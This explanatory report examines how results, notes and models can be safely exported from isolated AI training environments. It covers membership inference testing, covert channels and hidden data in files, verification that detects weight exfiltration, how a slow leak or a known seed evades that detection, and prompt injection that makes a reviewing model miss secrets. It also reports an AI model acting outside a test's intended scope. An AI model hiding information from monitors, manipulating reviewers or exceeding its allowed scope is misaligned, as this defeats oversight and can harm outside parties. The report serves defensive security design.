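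Fixed rules seem to work best where people repeatedly request the same few kinds of result, and negotiation seems better where they keep inventing new analyses. An organisation can also combine the two, as the LISSY service for income and wealth data does. Its software applies simple, strict rules and can hold doubtful requests for a person to review. LISSY handled 73,000 requests in 2018 with a small staff. SACRO, a newer tool for checking statistics, similarly lets a person override its recommendations.

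### When the result is a trained model

Output checking is harder when a researcher wants to take a machine learning model out of the environment. She might train one on hospital records to predict which patients will need intensive care, and other hospitals can use it only if it is released. Her report on the model's accuracy can go through the usual checks, but the model itself may be a file of millions of numbers, and no checker can tell by reading them whether they contain information about a patient.

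A model can memorise unusual cases from its training data instead of learning a general pattern, which is known as overfitting. Some simple kinds of model keep copies of training records because they predict by finding the most similar past patients.

In *Disclosure Control of Machine Learning Models from Trusted Research Environments (TRE)*, Jefferson, Mansouri-Benssassi and colleagues (2021) reported on interviews with 14 British and 6 foreign trusted research environments. None had mature processes or tools for releasing models, and their manual checks were probably unfit for the purpose. Kavianpour and colleagues later published the full interview study, with 22 participants from 19 environments. Five participants said their environments allowed the export of AI models, eight said theirs prohibited it, and five were prepared to consider it in future.

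Ordinary software was easier to release than trained models. Fourteen of the 19 environments let researchers take out source code, and none had received a request for a compiled program. Researchers can often avoid having to take software out by writing it outside and bringing it in to run on the data. That doesn't work for a trained model, because the confidential records shaped it.

#### Testing a model by attacking it

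If nobody can read a model, a checker can instead try to extract information from it. The usual test is a membership inference attack, which is used to infer whether a particular person's record was in the training data. To test for Mrs Jones's record, the checker trains dozens of similar models, some with her record and some without, and notes how well each predicts her outcome. If the real model's prediction is much more like those of the models trained on her record, the checker concludes that the real model was probably trained on it too.

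SACRO-ML, a free set of tools from the University of the West of England and its partners, packages such attacks for secure data environments. *Safe machine learning model release from Trusted Research Environments* (Smith, Preen and colleagues, 2022) explains that the tools warn researchers before training if they have chosen risky settings. For example, a decision tree sorts patients by a series of questions, and the usual software allows a branch to end with only one patient, much like a table cell with a count of one. The environment can set a higher minimum, which the researcher can't change.

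SACRO-ML attacks the trained model and writes a report for the output checkers. Some of the attacks are realistic, and others use more information than a real attacker would have, to estimate the worst-case risk. In another test, the attacker has a patient's record with one value missing and uses the model to guess it. Any useful model allows some good guesses, since age and weight, for example, are related to blood pressure. The tool therefore counts a leak only if the guesses succeed more often for people in the training data than for other people.

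Strong privacy attacks take a lot of computing because they require training many extra models. In *Predicting Privacy Leakage from Weight Spectral Density*, Preen and Smith (2026) trained 64 of these for their tests and looked for a warning sign in a model's weights that would take less computing. One measure, which roughly captures how close a network's weights still are to random, tracked the overall success of attacks better than the usual sign of overfitting, the gap between a model's performance on training data and new data. The tests used fairly simple networks and only two datasets, one of images and one of tables. The measure could perhaps help an environment's staff decide which models need the full attack test, but it can't yet replace that test.

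Some researchers think the danger of privacy attacks on machine learning models is exaggerated. *How Worrying Are Privacy Attacks Against Machine Learning?* (2025) points out that learning that someone's record was in a dataset usually reveals less than learning her diagnosis, though membership does give away the diagnosis if everyone in the dataset has the same disease. *A Critical Review on the Effectiveness and Privacy Threats of Membership Inference* (2026) concludes that membership inference attacks are unlikely to disclose sensitive information, because the training data would have to meet very strict conditions and the best attacks are unreliable against well-trained models unless the attacker uses a lot of computing power. This finding is reassuring for a small model that predicts hospital admissions. But the review leaves language models and image generators to future work, and notes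 that they have memorised and leaked training data.

#### What a failed attack proves

*Model Weights, Airlocks and Sandboxes* (Brännvall, Forsgren and colleagues, November 2026) examines how much can be concluded when an environment's attacks find nothing. A failed attack may mean that the model is safe, or only that the attack was weak. The paper calls the review at the exit an airlock. In draft guidelines issued in July 2026, the European Data Protection Board calls for tests of whether people can be identified from data or AI models, but does not explain how to design such a test or how to show that it works.

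Brännvall and colleagues give the example of a test that wrongly flags one record in a thousand. If the training data has 1,000 records, the tester should expect one flag even when nothing leaks. Three or more flags would occur by chance about 8% of the time. The test therefore can't reliably distinguish a harmless model from one that exposes two patients, who may be the people with the rarest and most recognisable conditions.

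They propose treating an attack like a laboratory test for a disease, which is validated on samples with known answers. A tester could plant records in a model's training data and see how many the attack finds. She would then report how small a leak the test can detect and how uncertain its result is, with separate figures for the most vulnerable records, since an average can hide them. Someone sufficiently independent of the release decision should run the test. This extends independent output checking to models, though the checker now has to judge the quality of an experiment as well as its result.

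Differential privacy puts a mathematical limit on how much one person's data can change a model, usually by adding random noise during training. The limit holds whatever an attacker knows or invents later. But noise makes the model less accurate, and for large models a strict limit often makes the predictions too imprecise to use. Some organisations rely on weaker evidence. Finland's health data authority, Findata, asks applicants to complete a questionnaire on how they built the model and plan to use it, and only one of its many questions is about attack testing.

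The choice of evidence matters more for a model than for most services because nobody can recall the weights once they are out. If a better attack appears in three years, it will work on every copy. The environment's operators can avoid this by keeping the model inside and letting outsiders send it questions. They can then limit who asks and how often, shorten the answers, or shut the service down, although they can't take back answers already given.

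## Whether checks can find information hidden on purpose

Most export procedures aim to catch mistakes, such as an overlooked classification marking or a table cell that covers only three patients. That is sensible for most organisations because, according to the NCSC, most insider breaches are not malicious and come from staff trying to do their jobs under awkward security rules. But isolated AI training has to withstand hostile states and dishonest insiders, who will expect an inspection and prepare files to pass it. One organisation in the NCSC's case studies found that someone had hidden very sensitive intellectual property in PDFs and photographs, including holiday snaps.

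### The confinement problem

Lampson (1973), in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, asked how a customer could run someone else's program on confidential data without the program passing that data to the program's owner. If a company uses a bought-in program to calculate its taxes, wrong answers are evidence that the program has miscalculated, but there will generally be no sign if it leaks the company's accounts.

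Lampson sorted the possible leaks into three groups. A program can store data where its owner can later read it. It can misuse a legitimate channel, such as the bill for the service, which the owner has to receive. It can also use a covert channel, one "not intended for information transfer at all", such as the load it puts on the computer. Later writers often also use "covert channel" for messages hidden in legitimate files. An evaluator's report is much like Lampson's bill, because it has to leave the isolated network, and suspect software may have helped prepare it.

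Total isolation would solve the problem, but Lampson considered it impractical. He proposed instead that the customer determine everything the program puts into the bill and into any covert channel. Companies already do this with purchase orders, where the seller publishes its prices and the buyer works out the amount. An easier option is to accept some leakage but limit the amount. Lampson thought that a suitably restricted bill could carry only "a few bits or tens of bits", and that eliminating the leakage entirely would take much more drastic measures.

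The US government later issued a manual on finding such leaks, the National Computer Security Center's *A Guide to Understanding Covert Channel Analysis of Trusted Systems* (1993). Eliminating them entirely still looks unachievable. In *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) consider it "likely futile" to try to stop every bit from leaving an AI data centre.

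### Why inspection can't prove that a file is clean

Suppose a program reports 1,000 test results to six decimal places when two would be enough. The four extra digits in each result can take 10,000 different values, so they can hold about 13.3 bits of hidden information (the base-2 logarithm of 10,000). The 1,000 results together can hold about 13,000 bits, or 1.7 KB, which is enough for some 280 words of English or about fifty cryptographic keys.

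A reviewer has no good way to tell whether someone has hidden a message in the last digits of the results, because the last digits of real measurements look random anyway. But rounding the results to two places on trusted equipment removes all 13,000 bits, whether or not they held a message.

Likewise, the room for a hidden message in any file depends on how many different versions of the file would pass inspection. If only one version would pass, there is no room, and each doubling of the number of acceptable versions adds one bit. A page of free prose has an enormous number of acceptable versions because its writer could have phrased nearly every sentence differently.

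*Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* sets out two mathematical results. The first is that a message hidden in a file can't hold more information than the file's unpredictability allows. Hopper, Langford and von Ahn published the second in 2002. If ordinary cryptography works, then for any check that a computer can run in a reasonable time, there is a way to hide nearly the maximum amount of information while setting off the check hardly more often than a file with nothing hidden in it would.

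The 2002 proof rules out a general-purpose scanner that could certify a flexible file as free of hidden content. It doesn't mean that every real attacker will succeed, because its hiding method may need an impractical amount of computing. Defenders can be much more confident of removing the room for a hidden message than of finding one.

### How often reviewers miss protected content

Organisations publish very little about how often their export reviewers or guards fail. The largest set of figures comes from paper archives. Starting in 1999, US Department of Energy staff re-read records that the government had already declassified and opened to the public, looking for nuclear secrets that should have stayed classified.

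The rate varied widely between batches. The Department of Energy found 840 pages containing such secrets in about 100 million, or one in 119,000. In a batch of about 1.28 million pages, it found 574, or one in 2,200. According to another of its reports, a batch of 4,031,160 pages had 1,193, or one in 3,400. The Federation of American Scientists described a 2006 report with a higher rate, 736 pages in about 465,000, or one in 630.

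These figures show that secrets got past official review, but they are not miss rates. Most of the released pages probably never contained a nuclear secret, so the original reviewers had nothing to miss on those pages. To calculate a miss rate, we would also need to know how many secret pages they caught.

There is better evidence that a second reader helps. Department of Energy staff auditing other agencies' reviews at the National Archives stopped the release of about 2,250 improperly declassified documents, some 22,500 pages. The second readers were independent and probably knew more about nuclear secrets than the first, which supports having a subject expert review exports. But all these documents had been cleared by accident. Reviewers would presumably do worse against someone trying to deceive them, and nobody seems to have published how much worse.

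An organisation could test its own reviewers with planted files, but it would need many of them. A reviewer who misses one file in twenty would catch all 60 planted files in a test about 5% of the time. Even a perfect score would apply only to the hiding methods the test's designers had thought of.

### The four approaches against each threat

| | Careless user | Dishonest insider | Compromised software |
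|---|---|---|---|
| Manual media review | Strong, if the reviewer knows the subject and isn't tired | Weak if the insider is the reviewer; better with an independent one | Weak, because the visible content may look entirely normal |
| Engineered transfer pipeline | Strong for markings, keywords and forgotten comments; weaker for meaning | Moderate; the insider can still reword a secret in plain text | Strong for the hidden parts of a file; weak for its words and numbers |
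| Egress limit | Little help, since most accidental leaks are small | Strong for model weights; almost none for a page of secrets | The same as for an insider, however skilfully the software hides the data |
| Output checking | Strong for the kinds of result it covers | Moderate; the insider has few kinds of file to use but may choose what to calculate | Fairly strong for rounded tables; weak for trained models |

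Human reviewers are most effective against careless users and least effective against compromised software that hides data in the output. Adding a second expert helps little in that case, because neither reviewer can see the hidden data.

Output checking largely assumes honest researchers, but it can still remove some information hidden on purpose. OpenSAFELY rounds its counts to stop readers from working out a patient's diagnosis by subtraction, and this also removes digits that compromised software could have used to hide information. If the suspect software does the rounding, however, it can choose which way to round, so a trusted program should repeat the rounding before the results leave the network.

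An egress limit works regardless of how the information is hidden, but only for secrets larger than the limit. For smaller secrets, the defender has to reduce the space in each file where data can be hidden.

### Defences that don't depend on spotting anything

A pipeline filter that rebuilds files in a simple format copies only the content it recognises as good, so it doesn't have to recognise bad content as a scanner does. Anything it doesn't copy is left behind, even if nobody knew the original format had a place to hide it.

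Rebuilding a file doesn't change its visible content, so a message hidden in the wording or digits will survive. Images are difficult for the same reason, because they contain a lot of fine detail that can be changed without a viewer noticing. To publish a graph, an evaluator could export the rounded numbers behind it and redraw it outside the isolated network.

Cankaya and colleagues apply the idea to network traffic. They designed a gateway for data centres covered by a future international agreement on AI, where inspectors would mainly suspect the operator. The gateway receives each packet and sends it on afresh at a fixed time. It overwrites every technical field the sender could have chosen freely, in some cases with random numbers. Neither side would trust the other to pick those numbers, so each commits to its own before seeing the other's, and the gateway combines the two.

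Nobody has yet tested the complete design. It also can't remove hidden information from the text of the messages, where Cankaya and colleagues expect by far the largest remaining leak. Taking results out on a disc avoids leaks through the network, but not through the text.

A trusted person can remove more hidden information than a program that rebuilds the file can. If she reads a page on one screen and retypes it on a clean computer, only the words cross. If she instead describes the page in her own words, only what she has understood crosses. Rewriting suits an evaluator's findings better than a transcript, where the exact words are the evidence. Neither method gives any protection if she is the dishonest insider.

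Software can do the rewriting. *An Application-Layer Multi-Modal Covert-Channel Reference Monitor for LLM Agent Egress* (Metere, 2026) describes a company's own tests, in which standardising and rewriting outgoing messages closed nearly all the hidden channels tried. The choice of whether to send a message still carries one bit. The defender has to trust the rewriting program, since a suspect model could hide a message in its own paraphrase. Rinberg and colleagues, whose succinct rewrites were about four times shorter than the originals, warn that errors introduced by rewriting can compound in later work.

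Fixed forms follow Lampson's advice about the bill. Suppose an evaluator reports 50 tests, each with a whole-number score from 0 to 100. The form can carry at most 333 bits, or 42 bytes, if someone outside the suspect software has already fixed the order of the tests, the file name and the time of release. A cryptographic key would still fit into 42 bytes, but the software would have to falsify most of the scores to send one, and repeating a few of the tests would probably expose the false scores. An attacker runs much less risk by changing unnecessary decimal places, because every result stays practically correct.

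Small amounts of hidden information add up, so the organisation also needs a budget for the total across all files. If the evaluator sends the same form every week for a year, the 52 copies could carry about 17,000 hidden bits, more than the spare decimals in the table of 1,000 results. Corrected and resubmitted files should count too. An egress limit measures a file's size, but this budget measures how much the sender could vary its contents. A short free-text comment can therefore use much more of the budget than a long list of test names that the recipients already have, which uses almost none.

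### Recomputing a model's answers

Transcripts are hard to protect in these ways, because rounding has no equivalent for prose and rewriting destroys the evidence. But a trusted computer can often work out what a language model's answer should have been. The model calculates a probability for every possible next token. Sampling software then picks one using pseudorandom numbers, which it generates from a starting number called a seed. The same model, prompt and seed should give the same answer. If compromised software has changed some of the tokens to carry a message, the answer won't match the trusted computer's.

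*Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* proposes a separate verification server that checks a random sample of the logged answers. The server feeds each sampled answer through the model in a single pass and compares every token with the one that the seed should produce. A single pass is typically three to ten times faster than generating the answer again. Sampling reduces the work further. If 1% of messages carry hidden data, a random sample of 460 has a 99% chance of including at least one of them.

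The match is rarely perfect even when everyone is honest. Chips may add the same numbers in a different order from one run to the next, which slightly changes the rounding errors and can change which token is chosen when two are almost tied. The server therefore has to tolerate some mismatches, and an attacker can hide information within that tolerance.

The researchers estimated how much room this leaves by running four open models on 500 prompts from real conversations. At each position, they counted the tokens that the server would have accepted and converted the count into bits. This gives an upper limit on the leak, whatever hiding method the attacker uses. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, a model with 30 billion parameters, the limit was below 0.5% of what unchecked text could carry, so a theft would take more than 200 times as long. In their example, stealing a 1 TB model would take more than 200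 days instead of about one. The paper gives inconsistent false alarm rates, below one in 100 in the abstract and one in 10,000 in the main text.

The remaining 0.5% comes to roughly 0.1 bits per token. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that a data centre with 200,000 chips writing text at full speed could still leak about 40 megabits a second. At that rate, a thief could take 1 TB in under three days.

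An evaluator exports far less text. An archive of 10,000 transcripts, each 1,000 tokens long, would have room for about a million hidden bits, or 125 KB. That is a millionth of a 125 GB compressed copy of the weights, but it is enough for about 20,000 words on how the company trained the model.

Turning the ceiling into a practical alarm is harder, because the 2025 paper leaves each organisation to decide how to combine the evidence from many tokens. Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026), in *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*, tried the simplest policy, raising the alarm at the first token that the 2025 method classed as dangerous. This policy flagged at least 98% of honest streams of 250 answers and missed every stream from an attacker who didn't know the seed.

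Their own test adds up weak evidence over many answers. It keeps a score that starts at 1, rises when suspicious mismatches are more common than in honest traffic, falls when they are not, and triggers an alarm at 200. As long as honest traffic resembles the traffic used to calibrate the test, it has at most a 1% chance of triggering the alarm, however long the monitoring lasts. The test caught every simulated stream from the attacker who lacked the seed, after a median of 6 to 14 answers depending on the model.

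An attacker who knew the seed could be much harder to catch. On Qwen3-30B-A3B, the test detected none of the streams that leaked about 0.03 bits per token within 250 answers. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues conclude that stealing weights through leaks this slow may be impractical, but that small secrets can still get out.

Recomputation can show that a particular model would have written a particular text, but not that the text is harmless. If the model has learned to hide information in its answers, a trusted copy will write the same words and the check will pass. The 2025 paper explicitly excludes leaks that are part of the model's intended behaviour. The method is therefore little help to an evaluator who suspects the model rather than the server.

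The method also requires that the verification server and its logs be free of tampering, and that the attacker be unable to choose the seed or predict which answers the server will check. It does not protect against theft through backups, developers' accounts or stolen hardware. It also cannot check an evaluator's own notes and code, because no seed determines what a person writes.

The tolerance for mismatches may shrink. Cankaya and colleagues point out that a model can already give bit-for-bit identical answers if the hardware, software and number of requests processed together stay the same. The Chinese AI company DeepSeek has published software designed to make a large commercial model reproducible with little loss of speed. An evaluator in an isolated environment has no customers to serve, so it could probably hold these conditions constant more easily than a commercial service could.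 If every token then had to match, compromised sampling software would have almost no room to alter a transcript, and the evaluator could keep its exact wording.

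## How long checking takes and how much can be automated

A slow check can weaken security, because people who need their results look for ways around it. An organisation may also narrow the check to save time, as DSS did when it let reviewers read only a fifth of a large printout. But a faster check may miss more, so an organisation has to judge how much time it can save before secrets start to get through.

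Reading alone can take weeks. Suppose an evaluator wants to take out one million words of transcripts, and two reviewers each read everything. At an ordinary pace of 200 words a minute, each needs about 83 hours, for a total of about 167. At six hours of reading a day, that is 14 working days each, and the evaluator waits 28 working days if the second reviewer starts only when the first has finished. An archive of 10,000 transcripts of 1,000 tokens each would hold roughly 7.5 million words and take one reader about 625 hours. Reviewers who keep stopping to consult a classification guide will need longer.

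### Why a ten-minute check can take ten days

The best evidence on delay comes from secure data environments. Checking can take over ten days at some of the busier ones, and typically takes longer for machine learning models, according to Smith, Albashir and colleagues in *Semi-Automated Checking of Research Outputs (SACRO)*, the final report of a British project to speed up checking.

The checks themselves are short. Alves and Ritchie report that Britain's Office for National Statistics handled some 2,000 requests in 2010 with five checkers, who each spent two or three hours checking one day a week. Over a 50-week year, that is about 15 to 23 minutes a request. OpenSAFELY's timed reviews were similarly quick. Most of the ten days must therefore be spent waiting, either for a checker to become free or for the researcher to answer a question.

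An organisation that responds to delays by promising a slower service may make them worse. Green, Kendal and colleagues (2024), in *Setting up output checking processes*, a guide from the University of the West of England, warn that response times tend to rise towards whatever target managers set. In their example, a service clears 85% of requests in one day and another 10% in three, while the last 5% raise new problems and take an indefinite time. Such a service should promise researchers a response within three days, even if the response to a hard case is only that it needs longer. Its internal target should be two days, so that managers notice a backlog early.

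Delay also affects how researchers behave. Green and colleagues think researchers are most likely to stray beyond their approved project where changing the approval is slow and cumbersome. Some services used to release intermediate results after a light check and require a second check before publication. Researchers mostly complied, but they regularly presented uncleared final results in public by mistake. The services later tightened the first check until they were effectively doing the full review twice. The guide now recommends a single check.

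### Routine and unusual requests

Alves and Ritchie sort requests using a scheme from manufacturing, where planners group orders by how predictable they are. "Runners" are routine requests, "repeaters" are requests that need some judgement, "strangers" are new kinds of statistic, and "aliens" are material that the environment was never meant to release.

Junior staff or software can check the runners (routine outputs), which frees experienced checkers for the rest. Ideally, a type of output is a stranger (unfamiliar) only once, because the expert who examines the first one also decides how to treat later ones. The first heat map, for example, might take an afternoon of discussion, after which heat maps become runners.

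Routine requests make up 80% to 90% of the total, but sorting saves a smaller share of the time. Suppose that out of 100 requests, 85 are runners that take 5 minutes each, 14 are repeaters that take 30 minutes each, and one is a stranger that takes four hours. The total is about 18 hours. Software that handled every runner would save about 7 of those hours, or 39%, because the 15 harder requests take the other 11.

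Researchers could do some of the sorting themselves by putting their runners in one request and everything else in another. In 2024, Green and colleagues knew of no organisation that required this, but they thought it could save time for both sides.

The proportions would be very different for an AI evaluator. A table of scores could become a runner once the developer had agreed which scores may leave the network. But a transcript is closer to an interview quotation, which Alves and Ritchie class as an alien. Green and colleagues found few guidelines for checking such material and advise services that accept it to be ready to write their own.

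### What checkers can leave out

Checkers can also save time by following Green and colleagues' advice to look only for disclosure and ignore the quality of the research unless a flaw affects confidentiality. A checker who notices an error can mention it, but the researcher decides what to publish. There is also anecdotal evidence that researchers take less care when they expect someone else to find their mistakes.

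For the same reason, the guide recommends checking statistics rather than whole papers. A paper gives checkers context, but they also have to read pages of argument that contain no information about individuals. Checking only the statistics saves no time if researchers submit them without the underlying counts, which they often do.

Organisations that supply data sometimes ask to see results before release. In their guide, Green and colleagues suggest finding out whether the supplier is looking for confidential information, misuse of the data or findings that worry it, and they prefer such reviews to be advisory, with a fixed time limit. An AI developer could hardly accept a purely advisory role when the results might reveal its own secrets. But it also has an interest in how its model's test results look, so a review that covered quality would let it delay an unwelcome finding.

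Much of this advice depends on the guide's stated assumption that researchers are not falsifying outputs or hiding information in files. The guide considers this well supported for its users. A service that could not rely on it would need to spend more time on every file, including the runners.

### SACRO's first look

SACRO, the tool that came out of the British project, checks statistics as a researcher produces them. To make a table with its central component, a program called ACRO, she types her usual command with "acro" in front of it. ACRO makes the table, tests each cell against limits set by the environment's staff, and immediately shows which cells fail and why. She can then merge some groups, have the program blank out the failing cells, or keep the table and write a case for an exception.

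*A Multi-Language Toolkit for the Semi-Automated Checking of Research Outputs*, by Preen, Albashir and colleagues, describes the tests that ACRO runs. By default, each table cell must cover at least 10 people or firms. Other tests check for dominance, where a few contributors account for nearly all of a total. Suppose a cell gives the combined sales of 12 firms, and two of them make 95% of those sales. The cell passes the minimum count, but either large firm could subtract its own sales from the total and get a close estimate of the other's. ACRO flags the cell because the top two firms' share exceeds the default limit of 90%.

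The results then go to a human checker, who sees the problem cells in red beside the researcher's explanation. ACRO doesn't assess the explanation. In Preen and colleagues' demonstration, it records "Trust me, I'm a professor!" for the checker to consider.

A pass means only that the output met the minimum tests. ACRO does not compare tables, so it can't detect disclosure by differencing, where a reader subtracts one safe table from another. Preen and colleagues explain that ACRO examines each result as the researcher creates it, while comparing tables would require finding all the other relevant outputs, under rules that few organisations have written down clearly. They were working on a way to flag at least some of these risks within a single research session.

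SACRO's *Consensus Statement on the use of Automation when Checking the Disclosure Risk* (2023) sets out a procedure in which at least one person still checks every output. Organisations including OpenSAFELY and the Office for National Statistics have adopted it. The tool first grades each output green, amber or red, and an environment that normally uses two checkers may then decide to use one. Members of the public whom the project consulted worried that checkers would stop concentrating when they saw a green report. Under the statement, environments should monitor the error rates of both people and software, which would show whether this happens.

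The published trial evidence is thin. Staff at the Grampian Data Safe Haven in Scotland ran SACRO on code and files from past projects that people had already checked, and also tried it from the researcher's side. They concluded that it was as accurate as a human checker and planned to build it into their process. But Smith and colleagues don't report the number of files, error rates or times for the trial, and agreement on 20 files would be much weaker evidence than agreement on 2,000. If the testers treated the earlier human decisions as correct, they also couldn't have found mistakes that both the people and the software made.

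The project's report also does not measure how much time SACRO saves. Most of the early feedback came from live demonstrations, because installing new software inside a secure environment is slow. A year later, Green and colleagues still described such tools as not yet in operation, although Preen and colleagues name several organisations that are deploying SACRO, including Public Health Scotland and Wales's SAIL Databank. The tool probably reduces careless mistakes, since researchers see the problems before they submit anything, but it is less clear how much it shortens a ten-day wait.

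### DISA's replacement for disc burning

In June 2025, the US Defense Information Systems Agency (DISA) approved a faster alternative to burning CDs for moving data between the unclassified and classified parts of Citadel. Citadel is the agency's software factory, a shared set of tools that military teams use to build and test programs. A cross-domain service from Amazon Web Services (AWS) now carries data between the two parts.

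Mohseni, who announced the approval, doesn't say which way the transfers go, but the circumstances suggest import. AWS's *Connecting Cloud-to-Cloud Infrastructure* (2020) describes the Diode transfer service as controlling data that flows to AWS's classified regions. Citadel may not use the same service, and that description is six years old. AFCEA's *Platform One Goes Secret* (2024) reports that the US Air Force's equivalent organisation was also considering Diode that year and wanted to push software from unclassified systems to classified ones at least once a day.

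Cloud transfer services can run from high to low, from low to high, or both, according to ExecutiveGov's *Army CIO Issues Cross Domain Solution as a Service Policy*, so the type of service doesn't show which direction Citadel handles. Its approval isn't evidence that automation has made export faster, because import checks are easier to automate.

Faster equipment also doesn't shorten the wait for approval. AFCEA's *Making DevSecOps More Available* reports that Matthew Palmer, a chief engineer at DISA, described at a conference a study of the agency's software development that found no technical problems. The problem was managers who felt it was their job to filter every release. Palmer wanted them to control the approved process instead. For exports, that works only where the process can define a safe result in advance, as it can for a runner.

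### Language models as reviewers

A language model could review the million words of transcripts without fatigue and in far less than the 83 hours a person needs. It could also compare a new file with everything released earlier, which human checkers find impractical and ACRO doesn't do. The model would have to run inside the isolated network, because sending the files to an outside service would itself be an export.

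In *The US government plans to use AI to help redact documents*, Dent (2026) reports that the plan covers documents requested under the Freedom of Information Act and notes that it might lead officials to withhold even more. A cautious model would have the same fault as the security officers who hold back any file they are unsure about. If an evaluator used one, it could remove the passages that the public most needs to see.

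The more serious danger is that the text under review can manipulate the reviewer. A language model receives both its instructions and the document as text, so it may follow a command planted in the document, which is known as prompt injection. A dishonest insider might add a line in tiny white letters saying that the security office has already cleared the file. Transcripts are especially risky because the AI model under test wrote much of the text and might have learned what persuades a reviewer similar to itself. ACRO isn't open to this kind of attack because a count of three is below the threshold of ten whatever else the file contains.

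Defenders can convert files to plain text, which exposes white letters and hidden comments but doesn't help against a persuasive argument in the visible words. Software can also split the archive into short passages and give each to a fresh copy of the reviewing model, so that a command in one passage can't affect the verdict on the next, but the model may then miss a secret spread over several passages. Defenders can also add a second reviewing model from a different developer. A trick that works on the first model may fail on the second, though the two could share weaknesses.

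The strongest safeguard is to let the model block or flag a file but never release one. If people still read everything, the worst a manipulated model can do is fail to help them, provided they don't read less carefully when it finds nothing. But having people read everything also loses most of the time that automation would save.

If people instead read only the 5% of the text that the model flags and a random tenth of the rest, one reader can check the million words in about 12 hours rather than 83. But if a planted command has stopped the model from flagging a bad passage, the random sample has only a one-in-ten chance of including it. That risk might be acceptable for a careless user's mistakes, which contain no planted commands, but it is much harder to accept for text written by a model that the evaluator already suspects.

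An organisation could measure the risk by planting passages that contain both a known secret and an instruction telling the reviewing model to ignore it. It would need to repeat the test whenever it changed the model. As with planted files for human reviewers, the result would cover only the tricks tested, and an attacker with a copy of the model could try thousands of others in private.

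## Taking an AI evaluator's notes, code and logs out of an isolated training environment

Outside evaluators already take findings out of AI companies, but from ordinary offices, because the facilities in the SL5 draft are still only planned. Evaluators read confidential material inside the company and write a report. The main control we know about is the company's review of that report, in which it decides which passages to cut before publication.

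### How evaluators get findings out now

In October 2026, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced "employee-like access" for a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), the team's six members work in Anthropic's offices on equipment the company supplies. Anthropic says it can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some would help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive. The evaluators see this material and publish evidence and reasoned conclusions about the risks.

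The terms have changed from one review to the next, and Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) under older ones. They read only the company's internal risk report, and Anthropic could veto their review or redact any part of it. It did neither, and METR changed some wording but none of its conclusions. The internal report contained examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, and these made the reviewers think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Readers of the review learned this, but they couldn't judge how serious the examples were.

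METR saw far more for its next assessment, which covered how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR received benchmark scores for unreleased models, internal training measurements and interviews with researchers, although Anthropic could refuse individual requests. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic could redact any non-public information from the published version, but METR could disclose that material had been redacted and whether a finding depended significantly on it. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

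METR could still publish its main conclusion. Most of its team thought Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though 1.3 or 3 times as fast wouldn't have surprised them. METR also listed the important evidence that it could and couldn't discuss. Some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what they covered.

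Anthropic's public risk report said that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa, the private version gave a central estimate just below two, and METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. The public wording was consistent with that estimate, but METR, which could judge it only because it had seen the private figures, suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

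In August 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 had taken actions outside the intended scope of a hacking exercise in nine of 43 runs, affecting real people and organisations. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) later examined the nine transcripts. AISI had run the tests itself, so it presumably already held the transcripts and only had to decide what to publish. If a model's weights may not leave an SL5 Network, AISI's staff would have to test it inside the network, and would then face the same problem as everyone else in exporting their results.

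OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors on 16 November. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that they have less than the employee-level access that Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, promised in September.

These accounts give more detail on who may cut a passage than on how a file leaves the building. METR's *Updates* describes the organisation's February 2026 policy on confidential information as a "high-level approach". The details, such as which file formats evaluators may take away and who inspects them, seem to be mostly private. That may be sensible for security, but it leaves companies designing an export procedure with little to copy.

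### The gap between import and export in the SL5 draft

The SL5 draft by Thiergart and colleagues doesn't fill that gap. It adapts general controls from NIST, many of which have blanks for each organisation to complete. The draft completes the blanks in the information-flow controls, including those for human review, only for incoming data. It requires all external data to wait in a separate staging area until it passes automatic screening.

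The clearest case is AC-4(15), the control on "unsanctioned information". NIST's explanation of the term includes both malicious code and information that is inappropriate for release from the network it came from. The draft limits the term to adversarial content, meaning poisoned training data, jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to break its rules) and other inputs designed to make a model fail. This definition leaves out secrets leaving the network.

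The draft's export controls mainly protect the weights. Hardware caps the traffic out of each Weight Enclave, and the two-person approval requirement focuses on operations on protected models and their cryptographic keys. The draft sets out no procedure for taking an evaluator's report out, although her testing software would go through a staging area and a detector on its way in. None of the draft's more than a dozen open questions covers how to release results.

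The draft leaves organisations to define whatever it doesn't specify, so a company could write its own procedure without contradicting it. The complete standard will build on Impact Level 6, the US Defense Department's requirements for cloud systems that hold secret information, so later versions may inherit the rules for release that the draft lacks.

The draft would also allow only people with the highest of five levels of vetting to enter the protected areas without an escort, and at least two such people would have to be present at all times. Anyone else would need a continuous escort, who would log all activities. Wireless devices, cameras and microphones would be forbidden. These rules would make it hard to photograph a screen, but the developer's staff could also see which evidence an evaluator was examining before she had reached a conclusion.

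### A worked example

Suppose an evaluator has spent a month testing a model inside an SL5 Network and asks to take out ten pages of notes, a table of 50 scores, 2,000 lines of code and 50 GB of logs. Both the example and the procedure are hypothetical. As in the earlier examples, the smallest useful copy of the model's weights is 125 GB, and the evaluator may take out 5 MB in total.

Before the work begins, the evaluator and the developer write down which facts count as secret, which scores may leave, how to round them and who will decide. Without this list, a reviewer can rely only on her own sense of what might embarrass or harm the developer.

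Each file then follows the same route:

1. Staff convert it to plain text on a computer that the suspect software has never controlled.
2. An expert from the developer, who knows the list of secrets, reads the result.
3. A second person reads it independently and decides without knowing the first decision.
4. Staff deduct the file's size from the 5 MB.
5. Both reviewers digitally sign the exact version that they approved.
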